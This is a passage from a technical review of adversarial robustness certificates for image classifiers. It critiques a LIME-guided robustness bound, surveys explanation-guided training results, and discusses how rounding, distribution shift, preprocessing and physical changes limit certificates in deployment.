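Flagging more features can only shrink the denominator and so raise the claimed bound, even though the model hasn't changed. In the counterexample, the claimed bound is the correct 0.0315 when nothing is flagged. Flagging 1,535 of the small weights raises it to 0.061, flagging all 3,071 raises it to 1, and flagging the large weight as well makes it infinite. Neither τ nor κ appears in the formula, so an evaluator could loosen both thresholds without lowering the bound.

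The claimed bound also doesn't change with the training it is meant to justify, because its denominator already leaves out the spurious features that the training suppresses. Wang and colleagues argue instead that suppressing these features makes the denominator smaller and so raises the bound. If the gradient penalty reduced the 3,071 small weights from 0.01 to 0.001, the true distance would rise from 0.0315 to about 0.246, while the claimed bound would stay at 1.

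The flagging rule also conflicts with the theorem. The rule flags a feature if its score or gradient exceeds a threshold, or if its score is unstable. The theorem requires every flagged feature to stay at or below the score and gradient thresholds. If both use the same thresholds and model, only features flagged solely for instability can meet this requirement.

A more charitable reading is that the rule flags features before training and the theorem describes the model afterwards, when the penalty has pushed the scores and gradients down. This removes the contradiction, but it requires checking the thresholds on the trained model, because the penalty discourages large gradients without ruling them out. The flagged set would also have to stay fixed, but the published procedure flags features again after each round. A feature that has dropped below every threshold then leaves the set, and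 its gradient returns to the denominator. The counterexample also shows that the bound can be wrong even when the thresholds hold.

Neither the bound nor its proof uses explanation alignment, although Wang and colleagues write in the abstract that the bound links alignment to robustness. They define alignment as the cosine between the gradient of the predicted class and the vector of absolute LIME scores, and they interpret a low value as a sign of vulnerability.

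The alignment would also work poorly in a bound. It compares unsigned scores with a signed gradient, so a linear model with weights 1 and −1 on two equally bright pixels has an alignment of 0, even though LIME and the gradient give the two pixels equal importance. And because the alignment is a cosine, it doesn't depend on the margin and can be 1 right next to the boundary, as in the earlier example with a bias of −0.99.

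### A repaired bound

A valid version has to use the gradient of the margin, hold throughout a region and count the most that the flagged features can contribute. Wang and colleagues don't give such a version, but it follows from the ordinary Lipschitz argument. Choose a ball of radius R around x and let n be the number of flagged features. For each competing class j, suppose that at every point of the ball

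- the unflagged part of ∇gⱼ has a q-norm of at most Aⱼ, and
- no flagged entry of ∇gⱼ is larger than κⱼ in absolute value.

The q-norm of the whole gradient is then at most

Lⱼ = (Aⱼ^q + n·κⱼ^q)^(1/q),

and the smallest value of gⱼ(x)/Lⱼ over all competing classes, capped at R, is a lower bound on the minimal distortion. For ℓ∞ changes q is 1, so Lⱼ = Aⱼ + nκⱼ. For ℓ2 changes, Lⱼ is the square root of Aⱼ² + nκⱼ².

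In the counterexample, A is 1, κ is 0.01 and n is 3,071. The gradient is the same everywhere, so R can be 1. The repaired ℓ∞ bound is 1/(1 + 30.71) = 1/31.71, which equals the true distance. The flagged gradients must be very small before they can be neglected. For all 3,071 flagged features together to add no more than a tenth to L, each gradient would have to stay below about 0.00003.

To use the bound, someone must prove that the limits Aⱼ and κⱼ hold for the trained network, for every competing class and at every point of the ball. Measuring gradients at the training images isn't enough, and neither is sampling them as CLEVER does. Fast-Lip can prove such limits because it computes a range for each entry of the gradient. But putting each entry's limit directly into the norm, without grouping the features, gives a bound that is at least as large. The repaired bound holds for any choice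 of flagged features, including a random one, so the proof doesn't depend on LIME. LIME could still help during training by selecting which gradients to reduce.

For the paper's ResNet-18, the proven limits would probably be very loose, because Fast-Lip's bounds become more conservative as networks get deeper.

Deleting the flagged entries would be justified if the deployed model always set the same features to zero first. The attacker could then gain nothing by changing them, and κⱼ would be exactly 0. Masking the training images doesn't achieve this, because a convolutional network such as ResNet-18 applies the same filters at every position and can still react to a pixel that was always black in training. If the deployed model ran LIME on each new image to choose the mask, an attacker could try to change the mask along with the image.

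### What the experiments measured

Wang and colleagues do not report the value of the bound for any image, or the values of the thresholds or the alignment score. They tested the method only by attacking the trained networks. Nayyem, Rakin and Wang (2024) described an earlier version in *Bridging Interpretability and Robustness Using LIME-Guided Model Refinement*, with the same CIFAR-10 results and some further details.

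The table combines results from the two papers. All figures are percentages of images classified correctly. A distortion of 0.01 is about 2.5/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. CIFAR-100 has photographs the same size as those in CIFAR-10, but sorted into 100 classes. CIFAR-10-C contains CIFAR-10 pictures with added noise, blur or weather effects, and its figures are averages over 12 kinds of corruption.

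| Data set | Attack and distortion | Baseline | Refined with LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | none | about 87 | about 85 |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM, 0.01 | 54.29 | 72.59 |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM, 0.03 | 21.95 | 50.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 0.01 | 44.06 | 71.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 0.03 | 2.81 | 39.15 |
| CIFAR-100 | none | about 61 | about 55 |
| CIFAR-100 | FGSM, 0.01 | 30.41 | 43.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD, 0.01 | 23.06 | 41.96 |
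| CIFAR-10-C | PGD, 0.01 | 50.47 | 84.81 |
| CIFAR-10-C | PGD, 0.03 | 1.79 | 60.44 |

The refined networks are clearly harder to attack with these methods. PGD lowers accuracy more than FGSM does, so the results don't show one common sign of gradient masking, where one-step attacks beat iterative ones. But neither paper reports results for AutoAttack or an adaptive attack, so the figures are only upper bounds on robust accuracy.

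The attacks could also have tested the bound. On CIFAR-10, PGD at 0.01 reduces accuracy from about 85% to 71.41%. So the minimal distortion is at most 0.01 for roughly 14% of the images, and a claimed lower bound above 0.01 for any of them would be false.

It is unclear how much LIME contributed to the gain, because the refined network also trained on FGSM examples, while the baseline had ordinary training. Training on adversarial examples improves robustness even without explanations. For instance, De Palma's adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network did about as well as the refined network under AutoAttack at 2/255, though the two results come from different networks and attacks. Isolating LIME's effect would require training the same ResNet-18 on FGSM examples with no flagged features, and again with randomly chosen ones. The 2026 paper's conclusion mentions ablation studies, which remove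 one component at a time, but the paper contains no ablation results.

The closest evidence comes from *Explainability-Driven Defense*, a 2025 paper from the same laboratory, in which Wang, Uddin and colleagues masked training images without adversarial training. They used a smaller network and Grad-CAM, which produces a heatmap from a network's last convolutional layer. One of their masks removed regions that mattered to the baseline but not to a ResNet-50, much like the comparison in the LIME method. On CIFAR-10 at 0.01, this mask raised accuracy under FGSM from 28.26% to 30.37% but lowered it under PGD from 8.91% to 8.26%.

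A second mask, which blurred the less important regions, gave about 10% accuracy under PGD at every distortion from 0.01 to 0.1, compared with 0% for the baseline from 0.02 upwards. Guessing among ten classes would also give 10%, although *Explainability-Driven Defense* presents the result as a gain in robustness. On CIFAR-100 the same mask gave about 1%, again the rate for guessing. These results suggest that masking alone does little and that most of the gain in the LIME paper came from the FGSM training, the gradient penalty or both.

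The two LIME papers also differ in ways that are not explained. For CIFAR-100 under PGD at 0.01, Nayyem and colleagues reported 27.61% for the baseline and 41.41% for the refined network, an improvement of 13.8 points, while the 2026 paper reports an improvement of 18.9 points. Nayyem and colleagues also described computing LIME maps for test inputs to find the spurious features, whereas the 2026 paper describes using the training data. If test images were used to choose the features, the test accuracy may be too high.

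The CIFAR-10-C results are the strangest. Under PGD at 0.01, the refined network is more accurate on corrupted pictures (84.81%) than on clean ones (71.41%), although corruption normally makes pictures harder to classify. Training on corrupted pictures might explain this. In the Grad-CAM study, the laboratory used 90,000 CIFAR-10-C images for training and 20,000 for testing. The full set has 950,000 images, made up of 95 corrupted versions of each of 10,000 photographs. Unless the split kept all versions of each photograph together, most test pictures would show a photograph that the network had already seen with a different corruption. Neither LIME paper reports whether it used this split. If they did, the results are weak evidence of how well the method copes with unfamiliar corruptions.

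Nayyem and colleagues also report that the refined network reached about 70% accuracy on corrupted images without an attack, but 90.72% on images with changed brightness after PGD at 0.01. Training on corrupted images wouldn't explain this discrepancy. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so a competent attack shouldn't raise accuracy by 20 points. The two figures probably come from different networks or different sets of images, or one of them is wrong.

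## Whether training for better explanations makes a model harder to attack

Robust networks tend to have clearer saliency maps, but some other property, such as small gradients, could produce both the robustness and the clearer maps. Training a network to have clearer maps therefore might not make it robust. Several groups have tested this by training networks on their own explanations. Most of these networks resisted attacks better than ordinary ones, but no experiment so far shows that the quality of the explanations was the reason.

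### Robust networks and clear gradients

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, checked whether clear gradients occur only after adversarial training. They smoothed an ImageNet network with Gaussian noise, then changed pictures step by step to raise the score of a chosen class, allowing changes with an ℓ2 size of up to 40, far above the usual limits on attacks. In an ordinary network this procedure only makes the picture look grainy. In the smoothed network it produced recognisable features of the chosen class, as it also does in adversarially trained networks. Kaur and colleagues judged this property, known as perceptually aligned gradients, by eye and did not establish its cause.

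A saliency map that looks clear doesn't necessarily highlight what people look at. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) compares saliency maps with records of where people looked in photographs of birds. For the top 5% of pixels, the overlap was 33.4% without adversarial training and between 31.8% and 34.2% with it, depending on the training budget.

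### Gradient size as a common cause

To a first approximation, an attack of size ε can raise a network's loss by ε times the dual norm of the loss gradient. Shrinking the gradient therefore weakens small attacks, whatever the gradient's direction, and can also clean up the saliency map. Lunk and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Ross and Doshi-Velez in which a penalty on input gradients improved both robustness and interpretability. Etmann and colleagues trained their networks with only a penalty of this kind, and the networks' robustness and alignment with the image rose together.

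Training for better explanations can shrink gradients as a side effect. Suppose a linear classifier has margin 0.7 and gradient (3, 4), and only the first feature is meaningful. Erasing the gradient's second entry leaves (3, 0) and, if the margin stays the same, raises the ℓ2 distance to the boundary from 0.14 to 0.23. This improvement comes from the shorter gradient, since rotating the gradient to (5, 0) gives an equally clean explanation but leaves the distance at 0.14.

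A fair comparison between two networks has to match their linearised distance to the decision boundary, which is the margin divided by the norm of its gradient. This norm must be the dual of the norm used to measure the attack. For ℓ∞ attacks it is the ℓ1 norm, which the rotation reduces from 7 to 5, so the rotation does help, raising the distance from 0.10 to 0.14. The margin matters because multiplying all logits by 10 makes every gradient ten times larger without moving any boundary.

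### Training gradients to point in a chosen direction

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, came closest to separating the gradient's direction from its size. For each training image and class, they added a penalty of 1 − cos θ to the loss, where θ is the angle between the gradient of the class's logit and a target direction. The penalty does not depend on the gradient's length, and the network never trains on attacked images.

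They tried several kinds of target. The simple ones point from the image towards an arbitrary training picture from the class, the average of the class, or the picture in the class most similar to the image. The more elaborate target comes from a diffusion model. It is the direction that makes a noisy image more like a particular class, minus the direction that makes it more like photographs in general.

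The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that two kinds of network classified correctly, without an attack and after AutoAttack. The ℓ2 budget is 0.5 and the ℓ∞ budget is 8/255.

| Training | ResNet-18, no attack | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Vision transformer, no attack | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 80.51 | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| Towards one picture per class | 79.46 | 46.63 | 13.50 | 78.06 | 15.47 | 0.21 |
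| Towards the class average | 81.41 | 47.25 | 11.24 | 78.98 | 13.73 | 0.17 |
| Diffusion model's direction | 78.56 | 55.39 | 23.97 | 85.75 | 61.02 | 22.1 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.49 | 56.57 | 37.59 | 62.20 | 42.80 | 24.62 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.79 | 60.82 | 19.63 | 72.81 | 42.99 | 8.13 |

For ResNet-18, adversarial training still gives the best result in each norm. The diffusion targets do much better than adversarial training on the transformer under ℓ2 attacks, but adversarial training works poorly there, with low accuracy even without an attack. On STL, a data set with only 5,000 training images, the diffusion targets gave 65.96% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks, compared with 46.33% for the better adversarially trained network.

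Ganz and colleagues also added their penalty to adversarial training. With ℓ2 training, accuracy under ℓ2 attacks rose from 60.82% to 61.73%, while accuracy without an attack fell by 1.25 points. With TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises changes in the predicted probabilities, accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks rose from 43.54% to 45.78%, and accuracy without an attack also rose. These gains are modest, but the baselines already resist attacks much better than an ordinary network does.

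It is doubtful that the meaning of the targets explains the gains. Pointing every gradient at one arbitrary picture per class worked about as well for ResNet-18 as pointing it at the class average, and neither direction is much of an explanation. A simpler reason may be that these targets favour smooth functions. If r_c is the representative of class c, the logit

f_c(x) = −½‖x − r_c‖₂²

has exactly the target gradient, r_c − x. The margin between two such logits is a linear function of x, so it has no hidden kinks and the linearised distance is exact. A network that imitates these logits may become robust because its margins are nearly linear.

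The diffusion targets could also pass on some robustness to noise, because the model that supplies them was trained on noisy images, even though the network itself is not trained on perturbed images. In theory, the targets are the gradients of an ideal classifier for noisy images, and randomised smoothing shows that accuracy under noise is closely connected with robustness.

The cosine loss neither rewards nor prevents short gradients, and Ganz and colleagues report no gradient sizes alongside these accuracies. Accuracy under attack fell from 55.39% to 30.43% when they doubled the ℓ2 budget, so the attacks did not fail completely. (Both adversarially trained networks scored lower at this larger budget.) But this training shapes the gradients that attacks follow, and the evaluation includes no attack designed for models trained this way.

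### Training explanations to stay stable

Boopathy and colleagues showed that a successful attack must change a complete two-class explanation by at least half the margin, so they reasoned that attacks should fail if training keeps explanations from changing. They added a penalty on the largest change in the explanation that a permitted input change can cause. One version, Int, searches for that input change. The other, Int2, searches for the input change that raises the classification loss most, then penalises the resulting change in the explanation. Both versions therefore train on perturbed images, as adversarial training does.

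The table shows accuracy in per cent on 200 CIFAR-10 images after 200 steps of PGD. All the robust methods used a training budget of 8/255.

| Training | No attack | 2/255 | 8/255 | 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.5 | 25.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Adversarial | 72.0 | 60.5 | 17.0 | 8.5 |
| Stable explanation of one class only | 68.5 | 50.5 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| Int | 73.5 | 63.0 | 27.0 | 21.0 |
| Int2 | 69.0 | 59.5 | 29.0 | 22.0 |
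| Int2 with adversarial training | 68.0 | 58.5 | 33.5 | 28.5 |

The adversarially trained baseline is weak. Its accuracy at 8/255 is only 17.0%. The ResNet-18 of Ganz and colleagues reached 37.59% against the stronger AutoAttack, higher than any figure in the 8/255 column. On MNIST, adversarial training did better than Int and Int2 at the training budget of 0.3, with 89.0% against 79.0% and 84.5%. At 0.4 it fell to zero, while Int scored 14.0% and Int2 38.5%.

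Even a clear win over adversarial training wouldn't show that the explanations themselves helped. A complete attribution adds up to the logit, so penalising changes in the attribution also penalises changes in the logits, which is a direct way to make a classifier robust. A useful control would penalise changes in the logits alone, on the same perturbed images. TRADES is similar to this control and scored 17.0% at 8/255 in the same comparison, but that baseline may also be weak.

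An explanation penalty can also fail. IG-Norm, an earlier method, limits changes in integrated gradients without using an adversarial loss. Its accuracy on MNIST was 41.0% at a distortion of 0.2 but only 0.5% at 0.3. Boopathy and colleagues argue that a penalty has to cover the competing classes too, and the poor results for their one-class version support this.

### Guiding explanations during adversarial training

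Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, added explanation penalties to adversarial training and then removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. Their loss has four parts:

- the usual classification loss;
- an adversarial term, which penalises changes in the predicted probabilities and in the Grad-CAM heatmap between an image and its PGD-attacked version;
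- a guidance term, which pulls the heatmap towards a greyscale copy of the image;
- a term that asks for correct predictions and consistent heatmaps on blends of two images from the same class.

The greyscale copy replaces a human annotation of the important regions. It is a crude substitute because it treats a white wall as more relevant than a black dog in front of it.

The experiments used a ResNet-50 on four collections of photographs and on pictures from four wildlife cameras. The figures are percentage accuracies after ten steps of PGD with a distortion of 0.02 (about 5/255).

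| Image set | Ordinary training | Full method | Without the guidance term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 38.51 | 98.23 | 97.34 |
| LabelMe | 4.24 | 55.66 | 55.66 |
| SUN09 | 7.04 | 52.19 | 55.23 |
| VOC2007 | 12.96 | 45.18 | 47.59 |
| Camera location 38 | 9.82 | 54.52 | 54.33 |
| Camera location 43 | 16.37 | 48.34 | 49.60 |
| Camera location 46 | 3.61 | 42.40 | 42.82 |
| Camera location 100 | 12.13 | 55.27 | 62.40 |

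Removing the guidance term left accuracy the same or higher on six of the eight sets. Average accuracy across all eight was 56.5% with guidance and 58.1% without it. Removing the adversarial term reduced accuracy far more, leaving accuracy under attack between 4% and 36% on the seven sets other than Caltech101. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial training may be enough for users who don't need explanations.

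They recommend the guidance term for its better explanations, but their own results are mixed. They measure how far the class probability falls when they remove the regions that the heatmap marks as important, and the full method did better on this in four of the eight sets. They also measure how much of the probability remains when they keep only those regions, and the full method did better on this in two.

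The version without guidance still penalises changes in the heatmap, so the comparison shows only the effect of guidance towards the greyscale image, not whether stable heatmaps help. The evaluation covers FGSM, PGD and two other attacks, but not AutoAttack or an adaptive attack.

Chen and colleagues also compared their method with a plain gradient penalty, which raised accuracy under attack on five of the eight sets and lowered it on three. Gradient size therefore doesn't fully explain the results either. Penalizing gradients at the training images can leave steep gradients at nearby points.

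Their theoretical argument has a similar gap. They bound the change in a prediction using the gradient at the input and a limit on how fast that gradient changes. This kind of argument is sound if the limit is proved, but they only argue informally that their training lowers it. Also, the Grad-CAM heatmaps that the training stabilises are not the gradients in the bound.

### A defence with clear gradients and little robustness

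In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis, that a model will be robust if attacks on it typically look interpretable to people. Their classifier receives several noisy, shifted copies of an image at different resolutions and combines predictions from several of its layers, using a rule that prevents any one layer from dominating. When they changed an image to raise the score of a class, recognisable features of that class appeared. They reported that, without adversarial training, the classifier reached about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255.

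*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* later traced much of this apparent robustness to masked gradients. Adaptive attacks removed most of it on both data sets, although the model's gradients still looked meaningful. The paper's first version overstated the drop in robustness because a programming error let the attack exceed the allowed perturbation. Fort found the error, and the corrected version reached the same general conclusion. The paper also cites ME-Net, an older defence with interpretable gradients but low robustness.

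The hypothesis is therefore false as a general rule, though it may still describe a tendency among networks trained in similar ways. It is also hard to test. The evaluators' attacks found some changes that looked like the target class and others that did not, and a weak attack that misses the uninterpretable ones can make a model appear to satisfy the hypothesis.

### Changing the explanation without changing the prediction

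An explanation can also change while the prediction stays the same. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) altered images almost invisibly so that the network's output stayed roughly constant but its explanation turned into a picture of their choice, in one example an image of text announcing the manipulation. This is compatible with the inequality of Boopathy and colleagues, under which a successful attack must change the explanation, but the explanation can also change without one.

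A model's designer has even more freedom, as Slack and co-authors showed by building models that deceive LIME. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) gives a general reason why gradients can be manipulated in a similar way. If the data lie on a surface inside the input space, the designer can leave the model's values on that surface unchanged and freely choose its slopes in the directions that leave the surface.

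A small example shows what this means for robustness. Suppose that all data lie on the horizontal axis, and a classifier has the score

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + h(x₂), with h(0) = 0,

where a positive score means class A. The choice of h affects no prediction on the data. At the input (1, 0), compare two choices:

- With h(x₂) = 0.01·sin(1,000x₂), the gradient is (1, 10), which points almost straight off the axis. But h never exceeds 0.01 in size, so the boundary is at least 0.99 away.
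- With h(x₂) = −10·max(0, |x₂| − 0.1), the gradient is (1, 0), which lies exactly along the axis. But the score reaches zero at (1, 0.2), so the boundary is at most 0.2 away.

The classifier with the cleaner gradient is about five times easier to attack. Checking gradients only at the data during training doesn't show which of these functions the training has produced.

### What attributions cannot show

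A further difficulty is that no attribution method fully describes how a model behaves. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) covers methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. If the class of possible models is rich enough, a user of these methods can't be sure of doing better than random guessing at two common tasks: finding spurious features and working out which change to an input would alter the model's output.

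A model with one feature shows why. Completeness forces the attribution to equal f(x) − f(a), where a is the baseline. This number gives the total change between a and x, but not whether the function is rising or falling at x, or how steeply. An attacker needs exactly that local information. (LIME's scores need not add up to the change in output, so the theorem doesn't automatically apply to the LIME-guided defence.)

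*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features fail even for simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes attributions to groups instead. According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. For example, if two pixels always have the same value, a model that uses only the first and a model that uses only the second make identical predictions on the data. Their explanations rank the pixels in opposite orders, yet each input is equally far from both models' decision boundaries.

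These theorems don't rule out that training for better explanations improves robustness. But they make it harder to define what such training should aim for, particularly for photographs, where neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated.

### An experiment that would isolate alignment

None of these studies matches linearised distances between the networks it compares. A decisive experiment would train two networks of the same design with the same well-tuned adversarial training, adding an alignment penalty to one and a plain gradient penalty to the other. The gradient penalty would be adjusted until both networks had similar linearised distances, in the dual norm of the attack, at the test images and at points around them. Any remaining difference in robustness would have to come from something other than gradient size.

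Matching would hide any benefit that comes from alignment making gradients shorter. The experiment therefore also needs an unmatched comparison, in which each network gets the penalty strength that works best for it at the same ordinary accuracy. This would show whether alignment achieves more than penalising gradient size directly. Another network, with gradients trained towards one arbitrary picture per class, would show whether the target has to be meaningful.

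An evaluator should then test both networks with adaptive attacks designed separately for each, and apply the same sound certificate to both. Choosing a certificate is difficult for adversarially trained networks, because verifiers can prove almost nothing about them at commonly used distortion sizes.

Networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 avoid this problem. Lunk and colleagues cite 2023 work that found clearer saliency maps in some of these networks, which makes such networks a natural place to test alignment. Because their Lipschitz constant is fixed, an alignment penalty could raise the certificate only by producing larger margins. If the penalty raised certified accuracy without lowering ordinary accuracy, the gain would hold against any later attack.

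## What a certificate covers once a model is deployed

A sound certificate is a theorem about a mathematical function, one input and a stated set of changes to that input. A deployed model runs as a program on a chip, receives new inputs, and may face attackers who make other kinds of changes. The guarantee applies to the deployed model only if someone accounts for each difference.

### Computer arithmetic

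Most verifiers analyse a network as if it computed with exact real numbers. Computers actually use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits, so almost every operation needs rounding. This rounding can make the result depend on the order of the operations. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 − 100 gives 0, because 100.4 rounds to 100, but 100 − 100 + 0.4 gives 0.4. The order in which a computer adds up a neuron's inputs can vary with the hardware, the software library and the number of images it processes at once.

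Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the network in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they hold for every output the deployed network can produce. Szász and colleagues proved that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness, and they built networks that show the difference. One of their digit classifiers was 0.11% accurate when a graphics processor handled images one at a time and 98.11% accurate when the same processor handled ten at once.

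Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, including β-CROWN and the mixed-integer tool of Tjeng and colleagues, and every one missed the hidden behaviour in at least two of the networks. One of those two misbehaved when the computer switched between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. The other behaved normally in all eight environments they tried, although other orders of addition would change its output. Running the verifier at higher precision doesn't help, because the deployed network still rounds. They expect a practically sound verifier to need a deployment environment with a fixed order of operations, and to match that environment's order, precision and rounding exactly.

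They designed these networks to mislead, so their result doesn't show how much rounding matters for an honestly trained one. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, studied both kinds of network. He attacked the certificates of a tool whose code Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) had proved correct with a program verifier in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*. They had also found soundness faults in earlier certifiers, but their own proof assumes that the network runs in exact arithmetic.

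For three ordinary networks using 32-bit numbers, Murray found false certificates only at ℓ2 distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. His search found none at the usual distances. He then altered the MNIST network's weights in a way that barely affected its accuracy. At a distance of 0.3, 9,549 of 10,000 test images were still certified, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. For a similarly altered CIFAR-10 network, at least 370 certificates were false, 7.9% of those issued. Rounding error is therefore a much bigger concern for a buyer who doesn't trust whoever supplied the weights.

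Murray's remedy adds an allowance for rounding to the Lipschitz check. Rounding can move a network's output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the network as executed has no useful Lipschitz constant. He keeps the constant L of the exact network and bounds the rounding error separately. Let E₀ be a limit on the rounding error in the margin at the input, and E₁ a limit on that error anywhere within distance ε. Between the input and an attacked image, the computed margin can fall by at most E₀ + Lε + E₁, so the input is safe if

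computed margin > Lε + E₀ + E₁.

The table shows the certified accuracy, in per cent, of four of his six networks. For the last column, he obtained tighter limits by also running the network with 64-bit numbers before deployment.

| Data set | ℓ2 distance | Exact arithmetic assumed | 32-bit execution | 32-bit, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
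| Handwritten letters and digits | 0.3 | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |

CIFAR-10 loses the most because its inputs are large compared with the certified change. The allowance for rounding grows with the size of the numbers in the calculation, while the allowance for an attack grows with ε. The check takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, after a one-off calculation of up to about three minutes per network. It rejected every false certificate from the earlier searches.

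The method certifies nothing at 16-bit precision. It covers standard floating-point rules but not fused operations or the special arithmetic of many accelerators. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, but the program itself is unverified. He cites work by Jin and co-authors on a different fault, in which rounding inside the certifier inflated the certified distances, so some adversarial examples lay within them.

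### From test images to new images

A certificate covers one input, and certified accuracy is measured on one test set. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) show in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that if new inputs come from the same distribution as the test set, expected certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack within the threat model. Their theorem assumes that inputs from different classes are at least 2ε apart and that no permitted change alters an input's true class.

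The test set gives only an estimate of expected certified accuracy. By Hoeffding's inequality, if 60% of 10,000 random test images are certified and correct, the expected share is at least 58.5% with 99% confidence. With 500 images, it is at least 53.2%. Both bounds assume that the images in use come from the same distribution as the test images. If a fifth of the images in use come from a night camera, for which certified accuracy is 10%, the overall figure falls from 60% to 50%, although every certificate for the test images remains valid.

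A system can avoid relying on the test set by certifying each input as it arrives and refusing to answer when the certificate is too small. Suppose an attacker with a budget of ε changes x to x′. If the system certifies x′ at distance ε, the certified ball around x′ contains x, so the model gives both the same class. An attacker within the budget can therefore force a refusal, but can't turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

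LipNeXt's results on CIFAR-10 show how many correct answers a model could lose by refusing inputs with certificates below 36/255. LipNeXt divides the margin by a fixed constant to get the certified distance, so an attack can reduce that distance by no more than the attack's own size. An image with a certificate of 72/255 still has at least 36/255 left after an attack of 36/255. The version trained only on original images certifies 58.8% of the test images at 72/255, so it would still answer at least that share correctly under such attacks. It certifies 73.2% at 36/255, but an attacker might force it to refuse the images with certificates between the two distances.

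Certifying every input is practical only if the certificate is quick to compute, as it is for Lipschitz networks but usually not for randomised smoothing. Mangal and colleagues mention verifiers that, on a small adversarially trained network, needed up to five minutes per image to finish on 80% of the images.

A certificate doesn't show that an input is genuine. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that adversarial examples can have certificates too, and researchers have found some whose certificates are misleadingly large. This is consistent with the argument about refusals, because an attack that changed the class must be larger than any valid certificate on the resulting image. A certificate of 0.5 rules out successful attacks up to size 0.5, but not one of size 0.6.

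A certificate does not show that the prediction is right. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a smoothed classifier that returns the same class with probability 0.75 for every possible input, so all its predictions are certified even though it is useless. They also recommend showing certificates only to trusted users, because an attacker can use a certificate to work out where not to search.

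### Preprocessing and sensors

Certificates usually apply to the numbers that enter the network, but the attacker may change the image before the software has cropped, resized or compressed it. If the preprocessing stretches distances by at most a factor K, a certified distance r at the network's input covers changes of up to r/K in the original image. Common operations affect this distance in different ways:

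- **Normalisation.** Many systems divide pixel values by their standard deviation. If that is 0.25, distances grow fourfold, and a certified distance of 0.5 at the network's input covers changes of only 0.125 in pixel units.
- **Resizing.** Averaging each 2 × 2 block of pixels at least halves the ℓ2 size of any change, so the certified ℓ2 distance doubles in the original image. The ℓ∞ distance stays the same.
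- **Cropping.** A fixed crop never enlarges a change, and the attacker gains nothing by altering the discarded pixels. But if another model chooses where to crop, an attacker may be able to shift the crop by one pixel. At a sharp edge between black and white, this can change a value by the full 255 steps.
- **Rounding to 255 steps.** Two values that differ by at most 8 steps before rounding still differ by at most 8 afterwards, so an ℓ∞ certificate of 8/255 survives. An ℓ2 certificate may not. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image lie just below a rounding threshold, a tiny change can move each of them by a full step. The resulting ℓ2 change is about 55/255, more than the 36/255 often used for Lipschitz networks.
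- **JPEG compression.** This format rounds the strengths of wave-like patterns in each 8 × 8 block, often coarsely. If the rounding step is 16 colour levels, a tiny change can shift one pattern by 16/255 in the ℓ2 norm. Six such shifts add up to about 39/255.

These calculations apply when the system certifies the image after preprocessing. If the original image was instead certified at distance r and the product later compresses it, moving it a distance s, the certificate leaves r − s around the compressed image, or nothing if s is at least r. For example, if an image has an ℓ∞ certificate of 8/255 and compression changes each value by at most 5 steps, at least 3/255 remains. Quantising the network's weights to save memory produces a different network, which needs its own certificate.

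Sensor noise with a standard deviation of two colour levels in each value of a CIFAR-10-sized photograph has an ℓ2 size of about 111/255, so a second photograph of the same scene would lie far outside a ball of radius 36/255 around the first. A system that certifies each photograph as it arrives can still guarantee its answer against later digital changes, but not against changes to the scene.

### Changes outside the norm ball

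Many changes that look harmless to a person are large in the usual norms. Brightening a whole picture by a tenth of the full range changes every value by 25.5 steps, more than three times the common ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. A small white sticker on a black surface changes some values by all 255 steps, and rotating a picture slightly can cause similarly large changes along its edges. Changing a single colour value by 9 steps is enough to fall outside an ℓ∞ certificate of 8/255, although the ℓ2 size of that change is only about 0.035.

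Mangal and colleagues list physical attacks that researchers have demonstrated, including glasses and T-shirts that fool face recognition and patches that make a vehicle's classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. Attackers outside the laboratory have used even simpler methods. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes several in its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me detected more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people, and in a later fraud case a man used wigs.

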